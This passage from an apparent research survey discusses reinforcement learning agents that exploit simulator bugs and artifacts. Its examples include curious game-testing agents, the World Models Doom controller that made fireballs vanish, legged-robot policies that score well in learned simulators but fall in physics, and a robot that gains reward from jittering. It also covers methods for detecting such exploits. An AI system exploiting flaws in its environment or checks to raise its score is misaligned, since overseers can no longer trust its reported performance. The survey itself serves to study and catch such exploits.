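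A simulator bug could have passed all these tests. If an object jumped whenever the agent pressed it into a corner, the world model would make large errors at first, and the frames would count as play while the object stayed nearby. The tests of prediction and recognition used fresh data from the same simulator, so a network that had learned the bug would have been right about it.

Haber and colleagues report no bug of this kind, but one rule of the environment is physically unrealistic. The agent has no arms and applies forces directly to any object it can see within two metres, while most robots have to touch an object to move it. The researchers say future versions will need more realistic bodies and better physics. They also describe a trap that can occur without a bug. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still whatever the force, so the world model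 can't infer the force and keeps making errors.

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded influence over a particular object:

influence = I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s)

This is the mutual information between the agent's action A and the next state S′ⱼ of object j, given the current situation s. Unlike empowerment, it treats all actions as equally likely instead of searching for the mix that maximizes the mutual information, and it measures effects on only one object. For example, a robot arm has no influence over a block it can't reach in the next step.

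With this reward alone, a simulated arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp a block, lift it and hold it in the air. When added to a task reward, it helped the arm reach a 60 percent success rate four times as fast.

Seitzer and colleagues also tested how well their measure detects influence. On a scale where 1 means it always ranks a situation with influence above one without, it scored 1.00 in a simple sliding game and 0.97 with the arm. In the sliding game, the correct answers came from the simulation itself, so a bug that let the agent move the object would have counted as real influence. For the arm, they determined the correct answers with a rule of thumb based on how far it could move in one step. A bug that needed contact would have passed this test too, but one that moved a block from across the table would have counted as a false alarm, because the rule reflects the fact that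 a physical arm has to reach an object to move it.

Cao and colleagues built an agent that seeks extra empowerment under a causal model, and compared its table of causal links with the true links. They used a simulated chemistry environment in which the links between objects form one of three patterns, and ran each experiment with four random seeds. Their main score, F1, combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of true links that the agent finds. In the most complicated pattern, their agent scored 0.97, and an earlier agent using the same causal discovery method scored 0.94. With a second discovery method, the scores were 0.93 and 0.85. Other tests measured success in tasks such as picking up and stacking blocks.

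A bug would affect these two measures differently. If the answer key lists the links that the programmers intended, an agent that discovers an extra link created by a bug loses marks, even though the link exists in the software. Those lost marks could expose the bug. In a stacking task, the same agent might score higher by using the bug. Cao and colleagues also moved objects to unfamiliar positions, but they used the same simulators and left physical robots to future work.

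### Curious agents as game testers

Game testers look for bugs, so they have a reason to count them. Most games don't model a real system, so their bugs are departures from the designers' plan rather than from the physical world. These bugs can still show whether a reward leads agents to effects that nobody intended.

At the game company Electronic Arts, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rewarded agents for reaching places that other agents had rarely visited. The map measured 500 by 500 metres and included climbable walls, lifts and difficult jumps. Whenever an agent was more than 5 metres from every recorded point, the software added a new one. At a point with N visits, an agent earned

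reward = 0.5 × (1 − N / 500)

so the reward fell to zero after 500 visits. A group of 320 agents explored 90 percent of the map in about a day. Agents that acted at random reached only the easy areas, although they restarted from previously visited places in the same way.

The researchers had planted bugs in the map, including missing collision boxes (the invisible shapes that make walls solid) and places where a player gets stuck. The curious agents found all of the planted sticking places and one that the researchers hadn't planned. In an early version of the map, agents also got stuck between two objects, and the physics engine eventually threw them into the sky. That incident is a clearer case of an engine error under a novelty reward than any in the published collections.

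The flight may have earned some reward, since it took agents through parts of the air that they had rarely visited. But Gordillo and colleagues don't report that agents learned to get stuck on purpose, and the game ended once an agent left the permitted area. They compared how much of the map their agents and random agents explored, but not how many bugs each group found. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) also measured coverage in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, and found that several curious agents working together covered more of a game, and faster, than a single agent did.

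Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, counted bugs. In a similar map, they recorded expert players taking the intended routes to four places that were hard to reach. The agents could then earn a novelty reward from random network distillation, an imitation reward for moving as the experts did, and a task reward for reaching the goal:

reward = α × novelty + (1 − α) × imitation + task

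The full method, CCPT, used a new α between 0 and 1 for each game and gave the agent that value. The other versions kept α fixed. The last column of the table gives the number of bugs per state visited.

| Version | α | Bugs found | States visited | Bugs per million states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPT | Varies | 13 | 1.91 million | 6.8 |
| Equal mix | 0.5 | 7 | 1.14 million | 6.1 |
| Novelty without imitation | 1 | 10 | 2.39 million | 4.2 |
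| Imitation without novelty | 0 | 1 | 0.84 million | 1.2 |

Agents rewarded for novelty found ten times as many bugs as agents rewarded for imitation. They explored more widely, which explains part of the difference, but they also found about 3.5 times as many bugs per state. One agent trained with the full method got over a wall by using a glitch that allowed unlimited jumps. Sestini and colleagues stress that it had learned to exploit the glitch and wasn't setting it off at random.

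This is the most direct controlled evidence that curiosity increases the number of exploits, but the comparison favours curiosity because an imitation reward encourages agents to stay near the intended routes, where they are unlikely to find a bug. No version used the task reward alone. Sestini and colleagues argue that such an agent would rarely reach a goal and, once it did, would keep repeating the same route. They planted many of the bugs themselves. They also give only one count for each version, so the effect of chance is unclear. Some of the faults, such as an object left close enough to a wall to help an agent jump over it, would also work in a physical building.

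An agent can also find a bug without the method flagging it. The novelty version flagged only 3 of its 10 bugs as suspicious, because it had no examples of intended play for comparison. CCPT flagged all 13 by picking out successful routes that differed greatly from the experts' routes.

### Agents trained only to win

Agents with a task reward can find many bugs without a curiosity reward. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) describes a test with two bugs planted in CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart. An ordinary agent that had learned to play met at least one of the bugs in a median of 706 games out of 1,000. An agent with an additional reward for finding bugs did so in 984. Agents that acted at random rarely found any, partly because they lost quickly. The ordinary agent did well because the bugs were where the cart was likely to go.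 The additional reward was for finding bugs, not for surprise or novelty, so the higher figure isn't evidence about the effect of rewarding curiosity.

Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, tested a task reward with and without a rule against repetition. Their agents tried to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. In 20 runs with the task reward alone, the agents found only two ways of scoring: a quick shot from the left (nine runs) and a backhand from the right (eleven runs).

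The researchers then trained agents one after another. An agent earned nothing for a goal if an earlier agent had used the same type of shot from within 2 metres of the same spot. Ten rounds produced the original two strategies and eight more. When the team first showed the method's results to the game's developers, six strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The 20 ordinary runs found only two strategies, so they found at most two different exploits.

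The rule therefore increased the variety of exploits, but not necessarily the chance that any one agent would use one. If the two original strategies were exploits, all 20 ordinary agents were already using them. The exploits also took advantage of weaknesses in the goalkeeper's AI, not errors in the physics. Some of the other strategies may be legitimate ways to score. A few agents scored without shooting, which the researchers hadn't expected and their software at first failed to record.

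Planted bugs are easy to count, but they show only that agents can find the kinds of bug somebody thought to plant. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) includes a way to count unplanted bugs too. One AI model plays through a quest without seeing the game's code and reports anything that looks wrong. A second model checks each report against the code and a list of the planted bugs, and gives separate credit for real bugs that nobody planted. The players in this study follow instructions and earn no curiosity reward. None of these game studies compared agents trained on a task reward, a novelty reward and a control reward over equal amounts of play, but the same check could be used to do so.

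## What happens when the behaviour leaves the simulator

Most of the agents described so far stayed in the software where they had trained. A few researchers have taken the next step and run a learned behaviour in the system that its simulator stood for, or in a closer substitute. Aljalbout and colleagues call the resulting difference in score the performance gap:

performance gap = | J_s(π) − J_r(π) |

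The policy, π, is the rule an agent has learned for choosing its actions. J_s(π) is the average total reward the policy earns in the simulator, and J_r(π) is what it earns in the real system. The performance gap is the difference between these two values, whereas the reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the real system. A simulator can be wrong about many things without creating a performance gap, as long as the policy doesn't depend on them.

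The agents in these studies earned task rewards for surviving, walking or following commands. The results show what happens to exploits in general, but not whether rewarding surprise or control produces more of them.

### The Doom agent and the fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the agent that made fireballs fizzle out and reports how it did in the original game. The game is a Doom scenario in which monsters on the far side of a room shoot at the agent, which has to dodge. The agent earns a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The scenario counts as solved at an average score of 750.

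Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of Doom played by an agent acting at random. One neural network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent was about to die. Fed its own predictions, the second network became a playable imitation of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then evolved a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside this imitation.

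In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all during some games. In other games, a fireball began to form but vanished as the agent moved. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this partly to the network's errors in unfamiliar situations. The controller could also read the network's internal memory, as if a human player could see the game engine's variables, so it could learn which movements pushed that memory into a state without fireballs.

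Their remedy was to add randomness. The network gives a probability to each of several possible next pictures, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the choice between them is. The standard method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a monster a 10 percent chance of firing and a 90 percent chance of standing still. The monster fires 10 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 16 percent at 1.3, about 1.2 percent at 0.5, and about once in 3.5 billion choices at 0.1.

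Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and ran them in the original game. The scores are average survival times ± standard deviation.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
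| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best public leaderboard entry | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were nearly perfect in the simulation but slightly worse than random in the real game. Of the five controllers, the one with the highest simulated score did worst in the real game.

The first row of the table can be explained without cheating. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the controller could score well without exploiting the simulator or learning to dodge. Raising the temperature helped partly by bringing the fireballs back.

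Randomness also makes the trick harder. To extinguish a fireball, the controller needs the network's memory to respond predictably to its movements. When the same movement can lead to several different states, a precise sequence of steps stops working and dodging becomes the better strategy. The table records only survival times, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each effect.

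Too much randomness makes the imitation too hard to learn from, which is probably why the real score fell again at a temperature of 1.30. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, argues that an agent that can survive in the noisier imitation can do well in the cleaner original. The result at 1.15 fits this, since that controller did better in the game than in training. But Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by running the controllers in the game, because the simulated scores just fall as the temperature rises.

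For harder tasks, "World Models" suggests returning to the real game to record new data, retraining the network on it, and repeating the process. The agent could collect this data under a reward for prediction error, which would send it where the network is most often wrong. This reward would help remove artifacts because the agent would earn it in the real game, where false predictions show up as errors. The paper only proposed this method, since one round of training was enough for its own tasks.

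### A four-legged robot that fell in every test

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found a wider gap in a more practical setting. In a system called the Robotic World Model, a neural network predicts the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, 50 times a second. Walking policies are then trained on these predictions. Singh, an independent researcher working mostly on a 2017 laptop, rebuilt the network from the published code and trained it on the only recording its developers had released.

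Policies trained in three of these rebuilt simulators fell in at most one of 512 episodes when run in the learned simulators. When Singh tested the same policies in what the audit calls physics, they fell in all 80 episodes.

"Physics" here means a physics engine. Singh built a model of ANYmal D in MuJoCo by hand and ran nothing on a physical robot. The recording came from Isaac Lab, another simulator. The audit therefore compares one hand-written simulator with a neural network that imitates another, and some of the falls could come from differences between the two engines.

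Singh had a good control for differences between the engines. The developers' own finished policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the MuJoCo model, so a robot could clearly walk there. Singh also trained a new policy in the developers' released network, again for only 500 updates, and it fell in 10 percent of episodes. This makes it less likely that the finished policy succeeded only because it was unusually robust. Differences between the engines are therefore unlikely to explain a policy that falls every time.

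As with the Doom agent, the policies that failed had scored higher in training. They averaged rewards of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in the learned simulators, while the policy from the released network averaged 2.07.

One cause was the recording, 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground in which the robot never falls. The part of the network that predicts the end of an episode therefore had no falls to learn from. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt networks the true lead-up to a fall, they predicted it within a fifth of a second in at most 12 percent of cases.

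This can't be the whole explanation, because the released network also missed all eight such falls by its own policy, yet policies trained in it could walk. The larger difference was how far the policies strayed from the recording. The failed policies reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from it than those of the developers' finished policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released network. More situations also fell outside the rebuilt simulators' training data, since the developers report pretraining on about 750 times as much. Only 12.8 percent of the walking speeds and turns that the policies practised were close to any in the recording. Because training reinforces whatever scores highest, it pushed the policies towards states and commands where the simulators' errors raised their scores.

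A common defence is to train several predictors and reduce the reward wherever they disagree:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × disagreement

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developers had used this method in a follow-up system and moved its policies to a physical robot. Singh's first rebuilt simulators lacked the penalty, so Singh rebuilt the network with five predictors and trained two policies with the penalty. One stood still and the other fell in every episode.

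The disagreement was a good guide to which predictions were worse. In the released network, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90 after 100 steps, where 1 is a perfect ordering. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. To cover the usual 68 percent of outcomes, Singh would have had to multiply it by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps. A larger λ can correct an estimate that is always too small by the same factor, but not one where the factor grows during a run. The disagreement understates the errors partly because the five predictors share 89 percent of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

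The penalty for disagreement can also be too strong. If walking earns 1 point per step and the penalty is 1.5, every step loses half a point, and the best plan is to end the episode. Something similar happened when Singh trained a new simulator on 6 million steps of data from the MuJoCo model. As policy training went on, the episodes inside the simulator shrank from 228 steps to 1, because walking lost more points than ending at once. The predictors in Singh's simulators disagreed two to four times as much as those in the released network, so a penalty that suited the released network exceeded the reward for walking in the new ones.

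More accurate predictions didn't reliably help either. Singh made 18 copies of the released network and trained each a little further on MuJoCo data. All 18 became better at predicting the MuJoCo robot one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. These measurements come from a robot that is walking properly, whereas a policy in training soon does something else. Singh suggests this is part of the reason but doesn't claim a full explanation.

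The audit covers one robot and one gait, and no independent group has repeated it. Its policies were also far from finished, since even those from the best simulators fell in 31 to 45 percent of episodes in a larger test. The audit is strong evidence that a policy can look safe in a learned simulator and fail completely outside it, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

### Jittering feet on a physical robot

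A hand-written engine can fail in the same way. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) reports a case with real hardware. The Open Ant is a 1.2-kilogram robot with four legs and eight motors, modelled on a simulated creature that many reinforcement learning researchers use, and it comes with its own MuJoCo simulation.

Lupu and colleagues give no scores but briefly describe early experiments in which policies earned high rewards in simulation by switching the motors rapidly back and forth. The feet jittered and the simulated robot moved forward, but the physical robot couldn't reproduce this. The mechanism is familiar from Cheney's soft robots, which vibrated across a simulated floor.

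The team then tested the suspected cause by sending high-frequency commands to the simulated motors and watching whether the robot slid along the ground. They adjusted two MuJoCo settings, which control how soft and how heavily damped the contacts are, until the sliding stopped.

They also gave the simulated motors a lag with a time constant of 0.12 seconds, because the motors were reacting too sharply to small errors. This probably made jitter less rewarding too, because a first-order lag with that time constant passes about 80 percent of a leg movement that repeats once a second, but only 13 percent of one that repeats ten times a second.

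In the experiments they report in full, Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation. They chose ten, including the fastest, with simulated speeds from 13 to 23 centimetres per second, and ran each on the robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but their ranking changed, and the policy that was best in simulation came sixth on the robot. The simulator now correctly predicted that these gaits would work, but still not which would work best.

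### Earlier work on evolved robots

Researchers who evolved robot controllers had met these problems decades earlier. In 1997, Nick Jakobi proposed minimal simulations, which model only the few features a behaviour should depend on and vary everything else at random from trial to trial. A controller that relies on a badly modelled detail then does well in some trials and poorly in others, so evolution discards it. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, credit the idea with some success on a six-legged robot, but object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to vary or by how much. Domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's settings during training, later made a similar approach routine.

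Mouret and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and real performance on a small four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two numbers. They ran ten evolutionary searches in a simulator, scoring each gait by the distance the robot covered in ten seconds, and then tested the best gait from each search on the real robot. These gaits averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 millimetres, larger than their average, so some gaits presumably transferred well while others hardly moved the robot.

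Only two numbers varied between gaits, so the team could map the whole range. They ran 5,500 trials each on the physical robot and in simulation, and filled in the rest by interpolation. The simulated map had four peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak. In one corner, gaits that scored highly in simulation did very badly on the robot. Elsewhere, many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both.

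Mouret and colleagues concluded that the simulator was accurate for some gaits but unreliable for those that depended on exactly how the feet slipped, and for those that kept the robot close to toppling, where small errors grow quickly. So they tried to learn where the simulator could be trusted rather than change it. Their transferability function scores each behaviour by how closely the simulation matches reality.

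Testing every behaviour on the robot would defeat the purpose, so the team estimated the scores from a few tests. Their method, inverse distance weighting, takes an average in which similar behaviours count most. In its common form, the estimate for a behaviour x is

T(x) = Σ wᵢ · Tᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / d(x, xᵢ)²

Tᵢ is the measured match for the tested behaviour xᵢ, and d is the difference between the two behaviours in simulation. The team described each behaviour by the distance the robot covered, its average body height and the direction it faced at the end. If the simulated robot leaps into the air and the physical robot doesn't, that one test lowers the score of every similar leap.

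The team then used evolution to search for gaits that were both fast in simulation and likely to transfer. Every 20 generations, they ran the most unusual gait in the population on the robot and updated the estimates, using about ten real trials in all. The resulting gaits covered similar distances in simulation and reality. On the robot, they went further than gaits from any other method the team tried, including evolution on the robot itself with 20 trials. But they fell short of the best possible gaits, which covered about 1,500 millimetres in either setting.

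In the crate example, an engineer had to supply the probability that the simulator was right about each place. A transferability function is one way to estimate such probabilities from experiments. The experiments require a real machine, and the search may pass over good behaviours that the simulator models badly.

### Telling an exploit from an ordinary mismatch

When a policy fails outside its simulator, it may have exploited an artifact, or small errors may have spoiled a sound behaviour. Anyone drawing causal conclusions needs to know which happened, because the supposed cause is false in the target system only if the policy exploited an artifact. Aljalbout and colleagues make a similar distinction between faults in the model itself, such as treating a flexible leg as rigid, and wrong values for quantities such as mass and friction.

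The size of the drop in score can't settle this, because a small error can ruin a sound behaviour completely. Lupu and colleagues found that the cheaper of their motors responds one time step late, a delay their simulation leaves out. Suppose a robot is leaning by an amount e, and its controller corrects the lean by a factor k at every step. Without the delay,

e(t+1) = e(t) − k · e(t)

With the delay, the controller is correcting the lean from one step earlier:

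e(t+1) = e(t) − k · e(t−1)

If k is 1.2, the lean shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step in the simulator. On the delayed robot, it swings back and forth and grows by an average of about 10 percent per step until the robot falls over. The principle that correcting a lean steadies a robot was still right. With a smaller k of 0.5, the lean dies away both in the simulator and on the delayed robot.

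Correcting the simulator is one of the most informative tests. If someone adds the missing delay and retrains the controller, it should find a gentler version of the same behaviour. When Lupu's team corrected the contacts, the sliding disappeared instead of becoming gentler.

It also helps to measure the effect itself instead of the total score. A gait that slips more than expected will often still move the robot forward, as all ten gaits tested on the Open Ant did. If rapid jitter moves the simulated robot steadily forward but doesn't move the physical robot at all, a simulator artifact is the better explanation.

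Testing a behaviour that the search didn't choose helps distinguish an exploit from a generally poor simulator. A poor simulator should mislead people about trusted behaviours as well as new ones, whereas an exploit affects the behaviours that training has selected. In Singh's controls, other policies could walk in the same MuJoCo model, and the rebuilt policies that fell had scored higher in training, so their falls look like exploitation. Mouret's robot is less clear, because the high-scoring regions that existed only in simulation suggest exploits, but errors in modelling slip could also have spoiled some reasonable gaits.

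Rankings are harder to interpret. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which compares the scores of several policies in simulation and reality. It is +1 if the paired scores lie on a rising straight line and −1 if they lie on a falling one. Applied to the five temperatures in the Doom table, the formula gives about −0.91. This is a rough use of it, because each controller trained in a different version of the simulator. A low value also doesn't prove that a policy exploited the simulator, since the Open Ant's gaits ranked differently in simulation and reality even though all of them worked.

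Another method is to record a run on the real machine, send the same commands to the simulator and see where the two separate. Aljalbout and colleagues give the average squared difference between the states as a measure:

replay error = (1/T) · Σ ‖ s_sim(t) − s_real(t) ‖²

When a recording from one simulator is replayed in another, the moment the two trajectories separate is probably more useful for finding an exploit than their average difference over all time steps. A sudden split when a foot touches the ground points to the contact model, while a slow drift suggests a wrong mass or friction. Only the first part of a replay is informative, because even a usable model drifts eventually. Singh's MuJoCo robot followed the Isaac Lab recording well for about half a second, but after two seconds the MuJoCo predictions were worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

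Sometimes a simulator artifact makes a sound policy fail. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a simulated robot that puts a can in the right place. In one physics step, the can's speed then jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot isn't touching it, and its kinetic energy increases about 12,000-fold. The can flies away and the benchmark records a policy failure. Such failures were frequent in tests of more than ten robot-control models. Discarding every policy with a low simulated score may therefore eliminate some that would work on a real robot.

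## Checks that can be made inside simulation

The energy of the can that flew away jumped although the robot wasn't touching it, so researchers can tell without a real robot that something went wrong. They can run several checks of this kind before any real trial, comparing a simulator with itself, with the laws of physics or with another simulator. Most of these checks don't involve the target system. Failing one is a reason to suspect an effect, which may still be false even if it passes them all.

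### Shrinking the time step

The cheapest check is to run the same behaviour again with a smaller time step. An effect that comes from chopping time into steps should usually fade as the steps get shorter, while a real effect should settle at a fixed value. For simple methods, the measured effect is roughly

E(h) ≈ E₀ + C · h

where h is the time step, C is a constant and E₀ is the effect that would remain with infinitely short steps. Two runs are enough to estimate it, because E₀ ≈ 2 · E(h/2) − E(h).

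Under the Euler method that Sims used for his swimmers, a limb that swings freely once a second gains 48.3 percent in energy every second if the time step is a hundredth of a second, and 21.8 percent if the step is half as long. Extrapolating from these two results to a step size of zero gives 2 × 21.8 − 48.3 = −4.7 percent, which is much closer to the correct answer of zero than either result.

When a run is repeated with a smaller simulation time step, the agent should make its decisions at the same moments as before, since more frequent decisions would change the task as well as the physics. A single run can also be misleading, because contacts can turn a tiny initial difference into a large one. *Predictable behavior during contact simulation* compares four engines on this sensitivity. An exploit that needs precise timing may stop working after any change, so it is worth retraining the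 agent with the smaller step before concluding that the effect has gone.

Some errors don't shrink when the time step is shortened. Suppose a box hits the floor at speed v and sinks v · h, the farthest it can move in one time step of length h. The Baumgarte correction then pushes it out at 0.2 · (v · h) / h = 0.2 · v. The time step cancels out, so however short it is, a box that the programmers meant to stop on impact leaves the floor at a fifth of its impact speed.

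Changing the time step exposes some simulator errors, but results that barely change can still be wrong. In *Contact Models in Robotics*, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) dragged a simulated cube across a plane with a growing force and varied the time step. Under cone complementarity, the approximation behind the robotics engines MuJoCo and Drake, the cube slid slightly above the plane at a height proportional to the time step, so shortening the step reveals the error. The method used by a third engine, RaiSim, gave almost the same energy at every time step, but a sliding cube lost less energy to friction than the laws of friction require. Le Lidec and colleagues rebuilt RaiSim's closed-source method from its published description, so the engine itself may behave a little differently.

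### Auditing energy and momentum

An audit adds up the energy in the scene and compares it with what the motors supplied. If E is the total energy and W is the work done by the motors and any other intended source since the start, then

E(t) ≤ E(0) + W(t)

because friction and collisions can only take energy away. Any excess came from nowhere. The can would fail this test, and so would a swimmer that gains energy with every twitch.

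The audit needs a tolerance because energy drifts in physics engines even when nothing goes wrong. *Dojo* (2022), which introduces a physics engine of the same name, describes a test for this drift. Simulated robots float without gravity, contacts, springs or damping. Their motors move at random for one second, and the software then tracks their energy for 100 seconds. The energy should stay constant, but in MuJoCo it drifted in every scenario. In Dojo it stayed within a narrow range that shrank with the time step, and momentum stayed constant to the limit of the computer's precision. These results are from Dojo's own developers and may not reflect current versions of either engine, but any researcher can run the same test to learn how much drift is normal for their simulator. The audit would miss an exploit that gains less energy than that.

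An audit also detects violations only of the laws it includes. Two solid bodies can pass through each other without creating any energy, so an energy audit can miss the error. Recording the deepest overlap between bodies helps catch it.

### Running the behaviour in a second engine

Engines handle contacts differently, so each has some faults of its own. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) explains that Bullet may stop its contact calculation before finishing, whereas Drake's solver must finish at every step. MuJoCo smooths the contact equations, which can produce unphysical effects when objects slip. A behaviour that exploits one of these faults should fail in an engine without that fault.

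Sound behaviours often fail too. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained controllers to make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot copy 14 recorded movements. They then ran each controller in other simulators and counted a run as a failure if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a metre. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
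|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100 | 32 | 23 | 50 |
| Isaac Sim | 14 | 96 | 60 | 4 |
| Genesis | 4 | 72 | 100 | 12 |

A humanoid robot can jump forwards in the physical world, so failing to reproduce a jump in MuJoCo does little to show that jumping is a simulator artifact. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use the PhysX engine, yet controllers trained in one mostly failed in the other. Different settings and small differences in timing can evidently make a humanoid fall.

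Reproducing an effect in a second engine can be more informative than failing to reproduce it. Suppose a researcher tests 100 real effects and 100 artifacts, and 30 of the real effects and 5 of the artifacts survive in the second engine. About 86 percent of the surviving effects are real, but so are 42 percent of those that failed, so a researcher who discarded every failure would lose 70 real effects.

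Le Lidec and colleagues also ran a walking controller for a four-legged robot under several contact models. On flat ground with good grip, the choice of model hardly affected the robot's speed. On bumpy, slippery ground, the speeds soon diverged because the models differ most when feet slide. A second engine is therefore least able to confirm a real effect when feet slide, which is also when an agent has the most contact errors to exploit.

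No engine can settle disagreements between simulators. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) cites earlier reviews, one of them covering seven engines, that found none was best at every task. Before testing a new behaviour in a second simulator, it helps to run a trusted one there. Singh did this with one of the learned simulators trained on MuJoCo data. It predicted the robot's movements 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead more accurately than the developers' released network did. But a policy that walked in MuJoCo couldn't walk inside it, so Singh could have learned very little from a new behaviour failing there.

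The two engines also have to be independent, and engines with different names aren't always. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), MJX and MJWarp are versions of MuJoCo for graphics processors, and Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both rely on PhysX. *Unreal Robotics Lab* (2025) reports that Newton, a newer simulator, uses MJWarp. If an exploit found in MuJoCo also works in Newton, the reason may be that both use the same contact model.

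Even unrelated engines share assumptions. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) points out that real contact forces come from repulsion between atoms, and that practical contact models reproduce the effects of contact but not this mechanism. Several engines may therefore agree because they all simplify contact in the same way.

### Randomising the simulator's parameters

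An agent trained under domain randomisation can still learn an exploit, because it usually maximises its average score over many combinations of friction, mass and other parameters. An exploit that scores 100 where it works and 0 elsewhere has a higher average than a sound behaviour that scores 40 everywhere, if the exploit works in more than 40 percent of combinations. An agent that can tell which combination it is in may also use the exploit where it works and the sound behaviour elsewhere.

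Randomisation works much better when it varies parameters that affect the task. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) describes a policy trained in Isaac Gym to drag obstacles out of soil. With full randomisation, the policy succeeded in over 90 percent of trials, both in a second simulator with a more accurate soil model and on a real excavator. A version trained by varying only parameters irrelevant to the task succeeded in less than 20 percent. The random layouts in hide-and-seek had a similar limitation because they did not vary the movement rule.

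Randomisation also changes only the values in a model, so it can't add anything the model leaves out. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026) make this distinction in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* and give an extreme example. They trained a policy to steer a single moving point through a maze, then used it to direct a simulated four-legged robot. Transferred directly, the policy ran the robot into a corner, because the robot can't turn as sharply as a point. A policy trained with randomisation reached the goal but didn't follow its simulated path.

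Changing the whole physics engine varies more than changing its parameters. Lei and colleagues also tested this by training controllers in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis together, then running them in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. These controllers succeeded in 56 percent of runs, compared with 50 percent for the best controllers trained in a single simulator and 4 percent for the worst. For one movement, they compared this method with ordinary randomisation. Controllers trained with random parameters in either Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10 percent of MuJoCo runs, as did controllers trained in both simulators together. Adding Genesis raised the figure to 100 percent. A result from one movement is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that combining Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim adds little variety because both are built on PhysX.

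### A contact model learned from real collisions

*CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of the engine with a model fitted to real collisions. This isn't purely a check inside simulation, but it requires only a few measurements and doesn't involve testing the behaviour itself.

A small neural network first learns to predict how two blocks will move after they collide, using 100,000 collisions simulated in MuJoCo with varied friction, damping, speed and point of impact. A robot arm then strikes a real block ten times while cameras record the motion. The software adjusts the friction and damping values until the network's predictions fit these ten collisions, then retrains the network very slightly to correct the remaining error. Finally, the simulator uses the network for collisions between the two blocks and MuJoCo for everything else.

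He and colleagues tested the network on 100 more real collisions for each combination of material and surface. For a half-cylinder, it predicted 76 percent of outcomes to within 10 percent, while MuJoCo, whose parameters had also been fitted, predicted 64 percent. The improvement was smaller for square and triangular blocks, from about 50 percent to about 55 percent. The team also trained policies to push the half-cylinder along a route with repeated strikes. On the easiest route, the policy trained with the new model succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot, and the one trained in plain MuJoCo succeeded in 4. On the hardest route, they succeeded in 5 and 1 attempts, respectively.

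A researcher could use such a model to test a suspicious effect. If a block flies off when struck in plain MuJoCo but not with the fitted model, the original contact model is the likely cause. But the network has learned only brief impacts, at speeds of 0.2 to 0.8 metres per second, and needs separate training for each pair of shapes. An agent could drive it into situations outside its training data, as the Doom agent did with its learned simulator. Fitting a model to real data is also not always enough. *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues, 2017) fitted six common contact models to recorded impacts and found a limit to how well any model of that type could perform. The fitted parameters were also hard to interpret physically, so a friction value that makes one engine accurate may not be a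 property of the object.

### Why surviving variation counts as evidence

Two theories of causation explain what these comparisons can establish. The first is invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2016. Suppose Y is an outcome, such as how far a box slides, and a researcher has measured it along with several possible causes in different environments. A set S of those variables passes if

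P_e(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment e

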